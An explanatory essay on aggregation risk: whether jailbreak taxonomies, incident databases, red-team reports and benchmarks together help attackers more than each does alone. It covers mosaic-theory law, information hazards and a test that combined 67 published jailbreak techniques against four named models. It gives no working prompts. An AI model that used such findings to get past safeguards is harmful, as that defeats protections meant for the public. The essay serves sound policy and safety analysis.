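# Aggregation risk in publishing AI jailbreak taxonomies, incident databases and red-team reports

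## What is published about AI jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies, universities, governments and volunteers publish classifications of how jailbreaks work, records of incidents, accounts of tests in which safeguards failed, and scores that rank models against one another. Most of these publications look harmless on their own. Aggregation risk is the risk that a set of them creates beyond the sum of the risks each creates alone. Its size depends first on what the publications contain and how much detail they give.

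### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

The models concerned are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and reply to written requests. A model that can explain to a student how a virus enters a cell may also contain information that would help someone start an outbreak, so developers add safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and limit who can use the riskiest functions.

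*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hazard, which is the kind of harm that could result (such as violent crime or a breach of privacy), from the attack, which is the method used to get harmful output from the model. One attack can lead to many hazards, and several attacks can lead to the same hazard. The distinction matters for publication because a report that a model sometimes produces hateful text describes a hazard without giving a would-be attacker a method.

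A single harmful answer is often of little use to an attacker. Someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a company's network has dozens of questions, and the later ones depend on how the earlier steps went. If every question needed its own jailbreak, the jailbreaking could take more work than the model saved. A universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, removes most of that work because the attacker can reuse it for each new question. The attacker can also share it with people who could never have found it themselves. Studies set their own thresholds for how wide the range must be, so two claims of universality may not mean the same thing. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, so a jailbreak that works for almost any request on one model may still fail completely on another.

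Testers have therefore begun to measure effort as well as success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking launched in July 2026 by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of malicious request. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. If strong safeguards mostly increase the time and labour a jailbreak takes, then a publication that saves an attacker time and labour undoes part of their effect.

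### Taxonomies

A jailbreak taxonomy classifies jailbreaks by how they work. Some are part of a broader taxonomy, such as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers all kinds of attacks on machine learning, from tampering with training data to misusing a finished chatbot. It is meant to give the field a common language on which later standards can build, and is mainly for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. University groups produce narrower taxonomies. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues ran a structured red-teaming challenge, in which participants competed to break models, and sorted 50 jailbreak strategies into seven families. They thought earlier classifications either missed much of the variety or sorted attacks by the harm at stake instead of by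 technique.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that writes shared tests for AI systems, has published the clearest example of what a taxonomy contains. MLCommons (2026) argues that before February 2026 most jailbreak testing relied on informal collections of attacks, so two organisations using the same label might be testing different things, and neither could justify its coverage to an auditor or regulator. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that such collections over-represent famous styles of jailbreak and leave less visible ones untested. Its taxonomy is for security teams, red-team practitioners, product engineers and academic researchers.

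The taxonomy is a tree covering single-turn attacks, which fit in one message to a finished model and use only the ordinary prompt box. It divides these attacks into four families, the families into eight categories, and the categories into seventeen mechanisms. Each division follows one explicit rule, and each mechanism has a definition, with cues for what belongs there and what does not. Each attack goes only under its dominant mechanism, so that two people working separately should classify it the same way. The taxonomy also records how common each mechanism is in the evidence and uses tiers to mark the mechanisms that matter most for testing. It excludes attacks that unfold over a conversation, corrupt a model's training or exploit the software around it.

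The single-leaf rule makes for clean statistics, but the tree has no place for prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates. This limitation is directly relevant to aggregation, and Maple and colleagues leave such prompts to a future version.

None of the seventeen mechanisms in the taxonomy was new; its contribution is to organize them. Maple and colleagues searched scholarly databases for work from 2015 to 2025. They added public code repositories and curated online lists because several important techniques had circulated among practitioners before any indexed paper described them. They also set up a fast track for attacks that suddenly become prominent in the press or the security community. They list as a benefit that the tree shows researchers which kinds of attack existing tests neglect. Attackers can see the same gaps, but knowing that a class of attack is under-tested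 is not enough to carry one out.

### Incident databases

An incident database is a public record of harms or failures involving AI systems. The non-profit Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020. It takes submissions from the public, and editors group the news reports about each event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the world's press. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics for attacking AI systems, with case studies of real attacks and exercises.

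The idea of an AI incident database comes from aviation and computer security, where shared records of failures help engineers avoid repeating them. Developers, researchers, journalists and policymakers use these databases. Jailbreaks make up only part of their contents, alongside car crashes, wrongful arrests, fraud and much else. An entry based on press coverage can usually be no more exact than the coverage itself, so it tends to give the product's name, the date, what went wrong and who was harmed. ATLAS is more technical because it is written for defenders who want to know the stages of an attack.

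### Red-team reports

A red-team report is a published account of a deliberate attempt to make a model fail. The term comes from the US military, which in the 1960s used "red teams" to imitate the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in cooperation with its developer.

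Red-teaming exercises vary widely in who does the testing and what they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, two generations of Anthropic's Claude and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some used hand-picked experts with plenty of time, some used crowds with limited time, and some used language models to attack other language models. Crowds tended to focus on whatever was easy to break, so harder risks could go untested.

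Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what testers publish about red-teaming exercises. Testers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. In one of these, Anthropic's researchers released a full dataset of 38,961 attacks to help others test their own models; the other two gave examples without the full set. All six exercises are old by the standards of the field, and developers now commonly report on red-teaming in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model. But the range from no examples to nearly forty thousand gives an idea of how much red-team reports can vary.

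Governments also publish such findings. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, and its trends report summarizes the results for policymakers, industry and the public. The accompanying *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as meant to cut through hype. The report describes trends without ranking named models or developers, and the institute withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

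These publishers have different motives. Developers want to show diligence, outside researchers may want credit or a fix, and governments want officials to understand what they are regulating. Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as an answer to every regulatory worry comes close to "security theater".

### Benchmarks and how they score

Benchmarks turn this scattered knowledge into a repeatable test with a fixed set of requests, a fixed set of attacks and a scoring rule. MLCommons says its jailbreak benchmark is for model developers, organisations that deploy AI, security researchers, auditors and policymakers. It suggests that developers can use the benchmark to demonstrate reliability under independent testing, and that regulators can use its figures when making rules.

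The Version 1.0 benchmark draws on a jailbreak taxonomy. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests across eleven kinds of hazard and sent each one to eight models, first in plain words and then altered by a jailbreak. They implemented twelve attacks, at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, all taken from published research, practitioner reports or community submissions.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack:

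attack success rate = harmful replies under attack ÷ all replies scored under attack

Maple and colleagues measure how much an attack raises a model's rate of harmful replies above its rate for the same requests without a jailbreak. They call this difference the "Resilience Gap". For example, if a model gives harmful replies to 50 of 200 harmful requests altered by an attack, and would have answered 30 of them unaltered, the rate rises from 15 to 25 per cent and the gap is ten percentage points. The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points over their eight models.

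The rate also depends on how a study defines success. Some studies count any reply that is not a refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and the strictest require a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates claimed by an attack's inventors. They attribute this partly to the differing definitions and partly to the age of the models in the original studies. A high published rate is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would get anything useful today. A low rate is only limited evidence of safety, because a model's replies vary by chance and an attacker whose first attempt fails may try again.

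Trying a jailbreak again requires query access, the ability to send inputs to a model and see its replies, which anybody with a chatbot account has. NIST's glossary defines the term in almost the same words, and Vassilev lists it separately from control over a model's training data, its source code or the model itself.

The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. When somebody publishes a jailbreak for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or retrain the model, and the publication may be out of date within weeks. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't recall or patch the copies people have already downloaded. All eight models in the MLCommons test were open-weight.

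### A ladder of detail

Published accounts of the same jailbreak can differ greatly in detail. The table lists the levels of detail from least to most useful to an attacker.

| Level of detail | What a reader learns | Where it commonly appears |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Somebody got past a model's safeguards | Incident databases, press reports, government summaries |
| Its broad class | What general kind of attack worked | Taxonomies |
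| Results by model | Which models are weaker, sometimes for which harms or attacks | Leaderboards, benchmarks, system cards |
| A worked instance | One exact input that succeeded | Some red-team reports and datasets |
| A reusable template | A pattern that takes new requests | Some research papers and online collections |
| Code | A program that produces attacks | Some research papers and open benchmarks |

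Operational detail, meaning information that lets a reader repeat an attack, begins with the worked instance. Maple and colleagues draw a similar line in the benchmark paper when they ask whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a skilled reader may rebuild an attack from a good description of its class, and a beginner may get nowhere even with working code. Results by model also fit the order awkwardly. They don't explain the method, but they show which models it works on, which someone with only a template would still have to find out.

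Taxonomies mostly describe broad classes of jailbreak. MLCommons deliberately kept its taxonomy at that level and included no verbatim templates, but other taxonomies illustrate their categories with real prompts. Incident databases name the product but rarely describe more than the existence of a weakness and its general kind. Occasionally an entry links to a news story that reproduces the exact input. Red-team reports vary the most in detail. The AI Security Institute's finding of vulnerabilities in every system it tested shows only that weaknesses exist, while Anthropic's 38,961 attacks are worked examples.

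Benchmarks vary nearly as much in what they publish. MLCommons kept the models anonymous in version 0.5 and named them in version 1.0, but withheld prompts, templates and code both times. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires submitters to release their attack materials openly so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

A publication's level of detail can also differ from that of the works it cites. The MLCommons method calls for at least one example per category, tied to the literature or another documented source, which is good scholarly practice. Some of those sources print the prompts or code that the taxonomy leaves out.

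## What aggregation risk is, and the argument that it matters

A taxonomy's risk depends partly on what else is public, and a short formula separates that part from the rest.

Let R be the probability that a given kind of attacker causes a given harm within a given time, for example that somebody without specialist training gets seriously dangerous help from a particular chatbot within a year. For two publications, A and B, the aggregation risk is:

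R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

R(A) is the risk when only A is public, R(B) is the risk when only B is public, and R(neither) is the background risk when neither is. In an invented example, the risk is 1 per cent with neither publication, 2 per cent with either one alone, and 9 per cent with both. Each publication alone adds one percentage point, so if the effects added up, the risk with both would be 3 per cent. The excess is 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6 percentage points. The 1 is added back because R(A) and R(B) both include the background risk, so subtracting them removes it twice.

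The same figures show how reviewing each publication alone can underestimate the risk. A reviewer who considers B on its own will estimate that it adds one percentage point. If A is already public, releasing B raises the risk from 2 to 9 per cent, an increase of seven points. The formula doesn't determine how to divide responsibility for the extra six points, but the second publisher is usually the only one who can still do anything about them.

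The excess can also be negative. If two taxonomies cover the same ground, the risk might be 1 per cent with neither, 2 per cent with either and 2 per cent with both, because the second adds no risk once the first is published. The excess is then 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. Much writing about jailbreaks repeats earlier work, so pairs like this are probably common.

Whether two publications' effects count as independent depends on the scale used. Suppose each publication doubles an attacker's chances whatever else is public, so that the risk rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent with either one and to 4 per cent with both. The formula then gives an excess of one percentage point, even though neither publication changes the proportion by which the other helps. Someone who thinks in proportions would call the two effects independent, but someone counting extra incidents would still treat the extra point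 as a real increase.

With more than two publications, the excess is the total rise in risk minus the sum of the rises each publication would cause alone. Ten publications have 1,023 possible combinations, and nobody can estimate the risk of each one. A reviewer can realistically ask only what a new publication adds to everything already public. The answer depends on the attacker, since an expert who already knows how to break the model may be equally likely to succeed in all four conditions.

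Privacy researchers have a similar idea. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls a privacy harm compositional when every step is lawful, removing any one step would have prevented the harm, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. This definition is stricter than the formula, which also counts combinations that only make harm more likely. The formula fits jailbreaks better because few publications are strictly necessary for an attack. An attacker who lacks one report can often find a substitute.

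### Three ways a combination can add risk

The simplest effect of compiling is to save search time. If two hundred papers each describe a jailbreak and only a dozen of the jailbreaks still work, an attacker could try them all, but a list of the working dozen makes that unnecessary. The list matters most to people with little time or skill, and it matters less as search tools improve. Given long enough, an attacker without the list would find the same jailbreaks, so this kind of excess shrinks when R covers a longer period.

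Complementary parts are different because each supplies something the other lacks, as an address and its key do for a burglar. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of AI agents that gather personal information, gives a realistic case. Someone posts a conference acceptance email with their name masked, and mentions in another post that the food near campus is good. The site displays the poster's region, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with their authors and affiliations. An agent that combines these details can narrow the poster down to a particular first author, although no single page identifies them. Studying the masked email alone for longer would not have helped much. Similarly, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that testing AI models one at a time misses harmful tasks an attacker can complete by using several of them.

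The third effect is that readers can compare targets and see where each is weak. If one report gives a model's results for a certain kind of harm and another gives a rival's, a reader needs both to work out which model is the easier target. Maple and colleagues list vulnerable systems among the things benchmark findings may reveal to adversaries. However, studies count success differently, so an attacker who ranks models using unrelated papers may pick the wrong one. A benchmark that runs the same test on every model removes that problem for both honest readers and attackers.

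A publisher would have to respond to each of these differently. Leaving out model names makes comparison harder, but it doesn't stop readers from combining two reports that each supply what the other lacks. Publishers can help prevent that by coordinating what they leave out, though this doesn't work for a list of papers that are already public.

### Compilations and the mosaic theory

Pieces of information that look harmless can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. American officials and judges argued about the problem long before chatbots existed. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

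The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The last condition serves roughly the same purpose as the subtractions in the formula, because it stops officials from attributing to the compilation dangers that the items already pose separately.

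The order also limits classification. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Nobody may classify information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Publishers of jailbreak research do not have to apply such tests, though a company that withholds a report about its own model could have any of these motives.

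In July 2008, under an earlier order with the same wording on compilation, the US Navy told its classifiers to consider compilations because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

The most careful case against it is in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which Arvin Quist prepared for the US Department of Energy in 1991. Quist separates compilations that only gather existing items from those to which an expert has added something, such as a judgement about which items are reliable. He thinks officials should never classify a compilation that only gathers unclassified items. One of his reasons is that each unclassified item, by definition, does zero damage to national security, so the damage from all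 of them together is also zero.

The argument that items which add no risk individually also add none together assumes, without showing it, that the items don't interact. If the risk is 1 per cent with neither of two items, 1 per cent with either one alone and 9 per cent with both, each item alone adds no risk but the pair adds eight percentage points.

Quist's better argument, which he calls the keystone principle, is that if a set of pieces reveals a secret, at least one of the pieces was itself secret and somebody cleared it by mistake. The remedy is to protect that piece, because an adversary can gather the others without help. He adds that reviewers should assume a highly qualified reader who already knows all the related public information. In the formula, this means measuring R(A and B) − R(A), the seven points, from the start. Quist and his opponents therefore disagree less about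 whether combinations can be dangerous than about what to protect.

His solution works best when one institution controls all the pieces, as when a government department can go back and classify the key item. But the publishers of jailbreak research are spread across companies, universities and countries, and the key piece may have been public for years by the time anyone recognizes it.

Quist also repeats a puzzle about where to draw the line. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. Should a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 499? Under the formula, the risk can rise with every silo on the list, but an official who has to stamp the document will struggle to choose a cutoff. Rules that restrict a "comprehensive" collection of jailbreaks raise the same problem when they give no way to tell when a collection becomes comprehensive.

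In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter requested readiness ratings for the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release them all, noting that different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed, accepting the Army's argument that the complete set was more sensitive. The Army, meanwhile, rewrote its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings confidential, as Quist would have advised. The generals worried that the full set would show the Army's combat potential. It would also have let readers identify the weakest units, as a leaderboard lets them identify the weakest model.

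### Why critics distrust mosaic claims

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, clears up much of the dispute by separating the theory as a statement of fact from its usual use as an argument for secrecy. It is uncontroversial that small pieces of information can become significant in combination, but that fact alone doesn't justify keeping something secret.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, explained the problem in a 2005 interview with WNYC Studios. A government agency withholds a document by claiming that an unknown adversary might combine it with other information in an unknown way. The person who wants the document can hardly prove that this will never happen. Pozen also saw no natural limit to the claim, since nearly any fact could become more dangerous when combined with another. He worried that agencies would use this argument when their other reasons for secrecy were weak.

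Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without examining what any particular hearing might reveal. The court accepted this and, paraphrasing the government's case, said that the court itself could not see the mosaic. Pozen found that remark crazy. Defense Media Network interviewed another critic, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, after he published a study of the theory in 2011. He thought the theory was ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything.

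Pozen knew of only one case under the Freedom of Information Act in which the government had used the theory and lost. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that let agents delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adapt. The court assessed the argument itself, found it too weak, and ordered the release. Pozen thought courts should give experts some deference but still ask whether the threat was realistic.

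His objection is serious for anybody who wants to restrict jailbreak research, and companies have the same temptation as agencies. No researcher could disprove the claim that "an attacker might combine this with something." But people can test jailbreaks, unlike spy craft. If a publisher names the publications, the kind of attacker, the model and the expected effect, that is a prediction, and a tester can try the publications separately and together. A publisher who won't name any of these hasn't yet given a reason to withhold anything. Publishing the details of such a test could create the very risk it measures, so an independent body would probably have to run it in private and release only the overall result.

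### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced much of the vocabulary for the wider subject. It defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information involved, and several of its categories match types of jailbreak publication.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Working jailbreak prompts and attack code are data hazards. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be enough for someone who can fill in the details. Sometimes showing that something is possible helps, because others then know that the effort is worth making. A report that somebody has found a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model could do this without describing the method.

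Attention hazards matter most for compilations. Bostrom points out that an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the best of countless ways to do harm. Drawing attention to a few especially effective ways shortens the search, even if all of them were already public. The more closely defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. A taxonomy that marks which mechanisms matter most for testing shortens the search somewhat, though a label for a broad class does so much less than a tested prompt would.

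Bostrom's "template hazard" is the risk that people will imitate an example, such as a bad role model or a rival's way of organising its work. The term does not refer to reusable prompts. His "enemy hazard", the risk that an adversary grows stronger by getting information, covers nearly everything in this field.

Aggregation risk cuts across the categories in Bostrom's typology, which mostly classifies hazards by the kind of information and the kind of harm. Two data hazards can combine as easily as a data hazard and an idea hazard. The typology has no separate category for combinations, although Bostrom notes that someone making a biological weapon would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry together.

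He is also more wary of secrecy than people who borrow his terms sometimes are. He writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Clumsy suppression can reveal to an adversary which ideas are valuable. Restrictions on information have often served special interests, and where the danger comes from partial information, the solution may be to publish more. These points put the burden of justification on whoever wants to withhold a jailbreak report, though they don't show that any particular report should be public.

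### Hard cases

A bibliography of jailbreak papers contains no jailbreaks, but it may still create aggregation risk, depending on how it was compiled. American courts have ruled both ways on almost exactly this question about lists of report titles. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release the unclassified titles in an index of its research. The department had begun to classify the index because it revealed trends. A 1978 decision let the National Security Council withhold a list of its policy memoranda, including the unclassified titles. The list was dated and in chronological order, so a foreign analyst could have seen which events worried the president and how quickly he reacted. The court left open the possibility of a future request for the titles in scrambled order.

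In 1987 an appeals court again considered the Defense Department's research index. It accepted that a compilation could be classified, but sent the case back to determine, among other things, whether a significant number of the entries were also in a catalogue that public libraries held. The same question is worth asking about a jailbreak bibliography. A long alphabetical list that anyone could get from a search engine has almost no excess risk. Most of the risk in a short list of the papers whose attacks still work on current models, ranked by effort, comes from an expert judgement that was in none of the papers.

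Two reports with different redactions are a purer example. Suppose two careful teams describe the same weakness, and each cuts the passage it considers most dangerous. If they cut different passages, a reader with both reports has the whole text. If either report alone leaves the risk at its baseline of 1 per cent and the two together raise it to 9, the excess is 9 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 8 points, so all the added risk comes from the combination. Quist noticed a related problem in the Defense Department's practice of classifying documents paragraph by paragraph. An official who judges each paragraph alone can miss what it reveals beside its neighbours, and he suspected that the department sometimes needed the compilation theory to repair the resulting mistakes. With two independent teams, there may be no official who sees both reports before they are published.

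The risk from a taxonomy without examples is harder to judge. Its definitions could help a reader organise prompts from other sources, and perhaps notice a type they had overlooked. But the prompts would be dangerous without it. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent with neither, 1 per cent with the taxonomy alone, 5 per cent with the prompts alone and 6 per cent with both. The excess from combining them is 6 − 1 − 5 + 1 = 1 percentage point, and the prompts alone account for the other 4 points of the increase. With figures like these, removing the taxonomy would reduce the risk much less than removing the prompts. Anyone who argues that taxonomies are dangerous needs to show that they help attackers much more than this, and more than the attackers' own rough sorting would.

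### The argument in five premises

The case for restricting publications because of what they add up to needs all of the following to be true:

1. The published parts are useful together, beyond what each offers alone.
2. Assembling them is cheaper for an attacker than discovering an equally good jailbreak independently.
3. The result works on a deployed model with its safeguards running.
4. Success gives the attacker a real capability gain, meaning something that other available tools don't already allow.
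5. Coarser publication would prevent or delay this at an acceptable cost to defenders.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that there is a danger, but a publisher has a reason to change anything only if premise 5 is also true.

An experiment could test whether the parts are useful together, and the formula suggests its design. Researchers would give volunteers A, B, both or neither and count how many in each group got harmful help. If people with both publications did no better than people with the more useful one, the premise would be false for that pair. The difficulty is that the study would have to be large. On the invented figures of 1, 2, 2 and 9 per cent, it would need about 285 people in each group, over 1,100 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the six-point excess at the usual level of statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, it should expect about three successes altogether,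 too few to settle the question. Automated tests of combined techniques can run thousands of attempts, but they measure how often a model complies rather than whether anyone comes to harm.

The premise that a compilation saves attackers effort fails if finding a jailbreak from scratch takes no more effort than finding one through the literature. Quist notes that Manhattan Project officials used fifteen person-years of effort as a guideline when they considered declassifying information. If a skilled tester can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, a compilation that reveals it saves an attacker very little. AI agents are making it easier to assemble information, as *Profiling for Pennies* illustrates for personal information. But the same agents could also make it easier to discover jailbreaks, so easier assembly doesn't support the premise unless assembly is also compared with querying the model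 until something works.

A jailbreak that works in a paper may fail on the product people use. Testers could refute premise 3 by assembling the public material, trying it on current systems, and showing that it works no better than asking plainly. They would have to test every model capable of giving the same help, because an attacker can choose the weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke two models for under $300 each but found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the other two.

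Those figures also complicate the argument, because reading the literature could save an attacker the most money on strong models, where an assembled jailbreak is less likely to work. It probably works on a weak model, but an attacker who could break that model for a few hundred dollars anyway saves at most that much. Aggregation risk is therefore greatest for models of intermediate strength, or where a combination happens to defeat a strong model that no single technique can. FAR.AI's testers presumably knew the published techniques, so their prices don't show what discovery would cost someone who didn't.

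Capability gain depends on the person as well as the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it schematically:

effective capability = f(the user's own capability, the AI's capability, outside access)

Outside access covers things like tools and information. The gain from a jailbreak is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what they could do with their best alternative. If an open-weight model of similar ability answers the same questions freely, the gain is close to zero, even if the jailbreak embarrasses the developer. The gain may also be small for an expert who already knew the answer or a complete beginner who can't use it. A controlled trial on safe substitute tasks would be evidence against premise 4 if people with a jailbroken model did no better than people with a search engine and the unrestricted models already available.

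Premise 5, the one that people who worry about aggregation skip most often, is that publishing less hinders attackers and still leaves defenders enough to work on. Maple and colleagues think benchmark reports can still include aggregate results, system versions, broad attack categories, scoring methods and sanitised examples. The premise would fail if attackers rebuilt the missing details within days, or if developers fixed noticeably fewer weaknesses because outside researchers could no longer check the findings. A delay has some value when the developer uses it to repair the model. For open-weight copies that nobody can repair, it only postpones the problem, though defenders may still find some use for the time.

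Quist concedes in a footnote that the risks of separate releases may add up while some of their benefits are identical and should be counted only once. Advocates of openness should take this seriously. The tenth report on a weakness may be no help to developers and still contain the one detail that the other nine left out. Defenders would lose almost nothing if its author cut that detail. But the author controls only the tenth report, and if an eleventh team publishes the detail a month later, the cut will have delayed its release by only a month.

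## Whether published techniques work when combined

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard test comes closest to a direct trial of the argument's first three premises. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They built software to combine the techniques and ran the combinations against four companies' flagship models. Two of the models failed often, and the other two never failed.

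### FAR.AI's test

The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, even after Timm and colleagues excluded those whose parts don't fit together. They could test only a tiny fraction, so software drew 1,000 combinations largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500 by hand from the same techniques.

The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the testers screened every combination on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping any that worked on fewer than half. A remaining combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in at least one domain. This is a high bar for reliability but a modest one for breadth, since a jailbreak that worked only on questions about explosives would qualify.

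Every attack was static, meaning that the testers did not change it in response to the model's replies. The models ran on their developers' servers, with whatever safeguards the developers had put in place. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks in each sample.

| Model | Random search (1,000 combinations) | Expert-guided (500 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
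| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is good evidence for premise 3, that an assembled jailbreak works on a deployed model. Without a jailbreak, all the models refused nearly every chemistry and explosives request, so the combinations clearly had an effect. If the random sample is representative, about six million combinations work on Grok 4.5 alone, though most of them would be slight variations on each other.

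The zeros are harder to interpret. If 0.3 per cent of all combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, there would be 300,000 working combinations in a hundred million, yet a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty. The expert's failure makes a success rate that high less likely but can't rule it out. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak from elsewhere that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has no obvious reason to undermine its results.

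Skilled people with enough time can do better than a fixed list of attacks. The AI Security Institute's experts broke every system they tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on that work, Davies reported that the time they needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, independently tried a combination of published techniques on 23 models and found that it worked almost every time on some and never on others.

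### What the expert added

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both samples drew on the same 67 techniques, so the difference must come from something the list doesn't contain.

Much of the expert's advantage seems to have come from knowing which techniques to leave out. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random combinations with and without each technique. The expert used five techniques far more often than random search did, and all five raised the success rate. Five techniques that the expert never used made almost no difference or lowered it. The expert doesn't appear to have found new kinds of weakness, because expert and random success rates rose and fell together across the two weaker models and five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1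 would be perfect agreement).

A reader who combined the listed techniques blindly would have had about a 1 in 16 chance per attempt of a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and 1 in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's chances were about 3 in 4 on Grok and nearly 1 in 2 on Gemini. The expert acquired that judgement through practice, but a table could convey part of it with a single column marking which techniques still work. As with the bibliography of jailbreak papers, ranking the techniques is more dangerous than listing them. FAR.AI's public report identifies the techniques in this comparison only by number.

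Nobody knows how much of the gap such a column would close. Part of the expert's skill may be judging which techniques suit each other, which is harder to write down. A third sample, drawn at random from only the techniques the expert favoured, would have separated that skill from the choice of individual techniques. The comparison also relies on one red-teamer. Another might have done worse, though this one was handicapped by having to spread the 500 choices evenly over the main types of attack without tailoring them to any model.

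Random search isn't a good stand-in for a beginner, either, because FAR.AI's staff had already turned each technique into working software, usually by adapting it rather than copying it. Developers patch prompts that circulate widely, which is fairly easy, but the ideas behind those prompts survive in new wordings. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact public prompts to work less well and treated public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks."

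They assumed this when they designed the test. They did not run the original prompts alongside their own versions, which would have shown how quickly published prompts lose their value. But if they are right, the ladder of detail needs a qualification. On the day it appears, a worked instance is the most convenient thing for an attacker to have, but a description of the general idea may stay useful for longer to someone who can rebuild the attack. A beginner who can only copy and paste depends on prompts that developers have not yet patched, or on copies of open-weight models, which developers cannot patch.

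### Known attacks one at a time

The MLCommons benchmark gives a rough measure of how well published attacks work separately. Maple and colleagues report that the share of unsafe responses from the eight open-weight models they tested rose from 11.08 per cent with plain prompts to 18.65 per cent under attack. These figures exclude one of the twelve attacks, which the automated grader could not handle.

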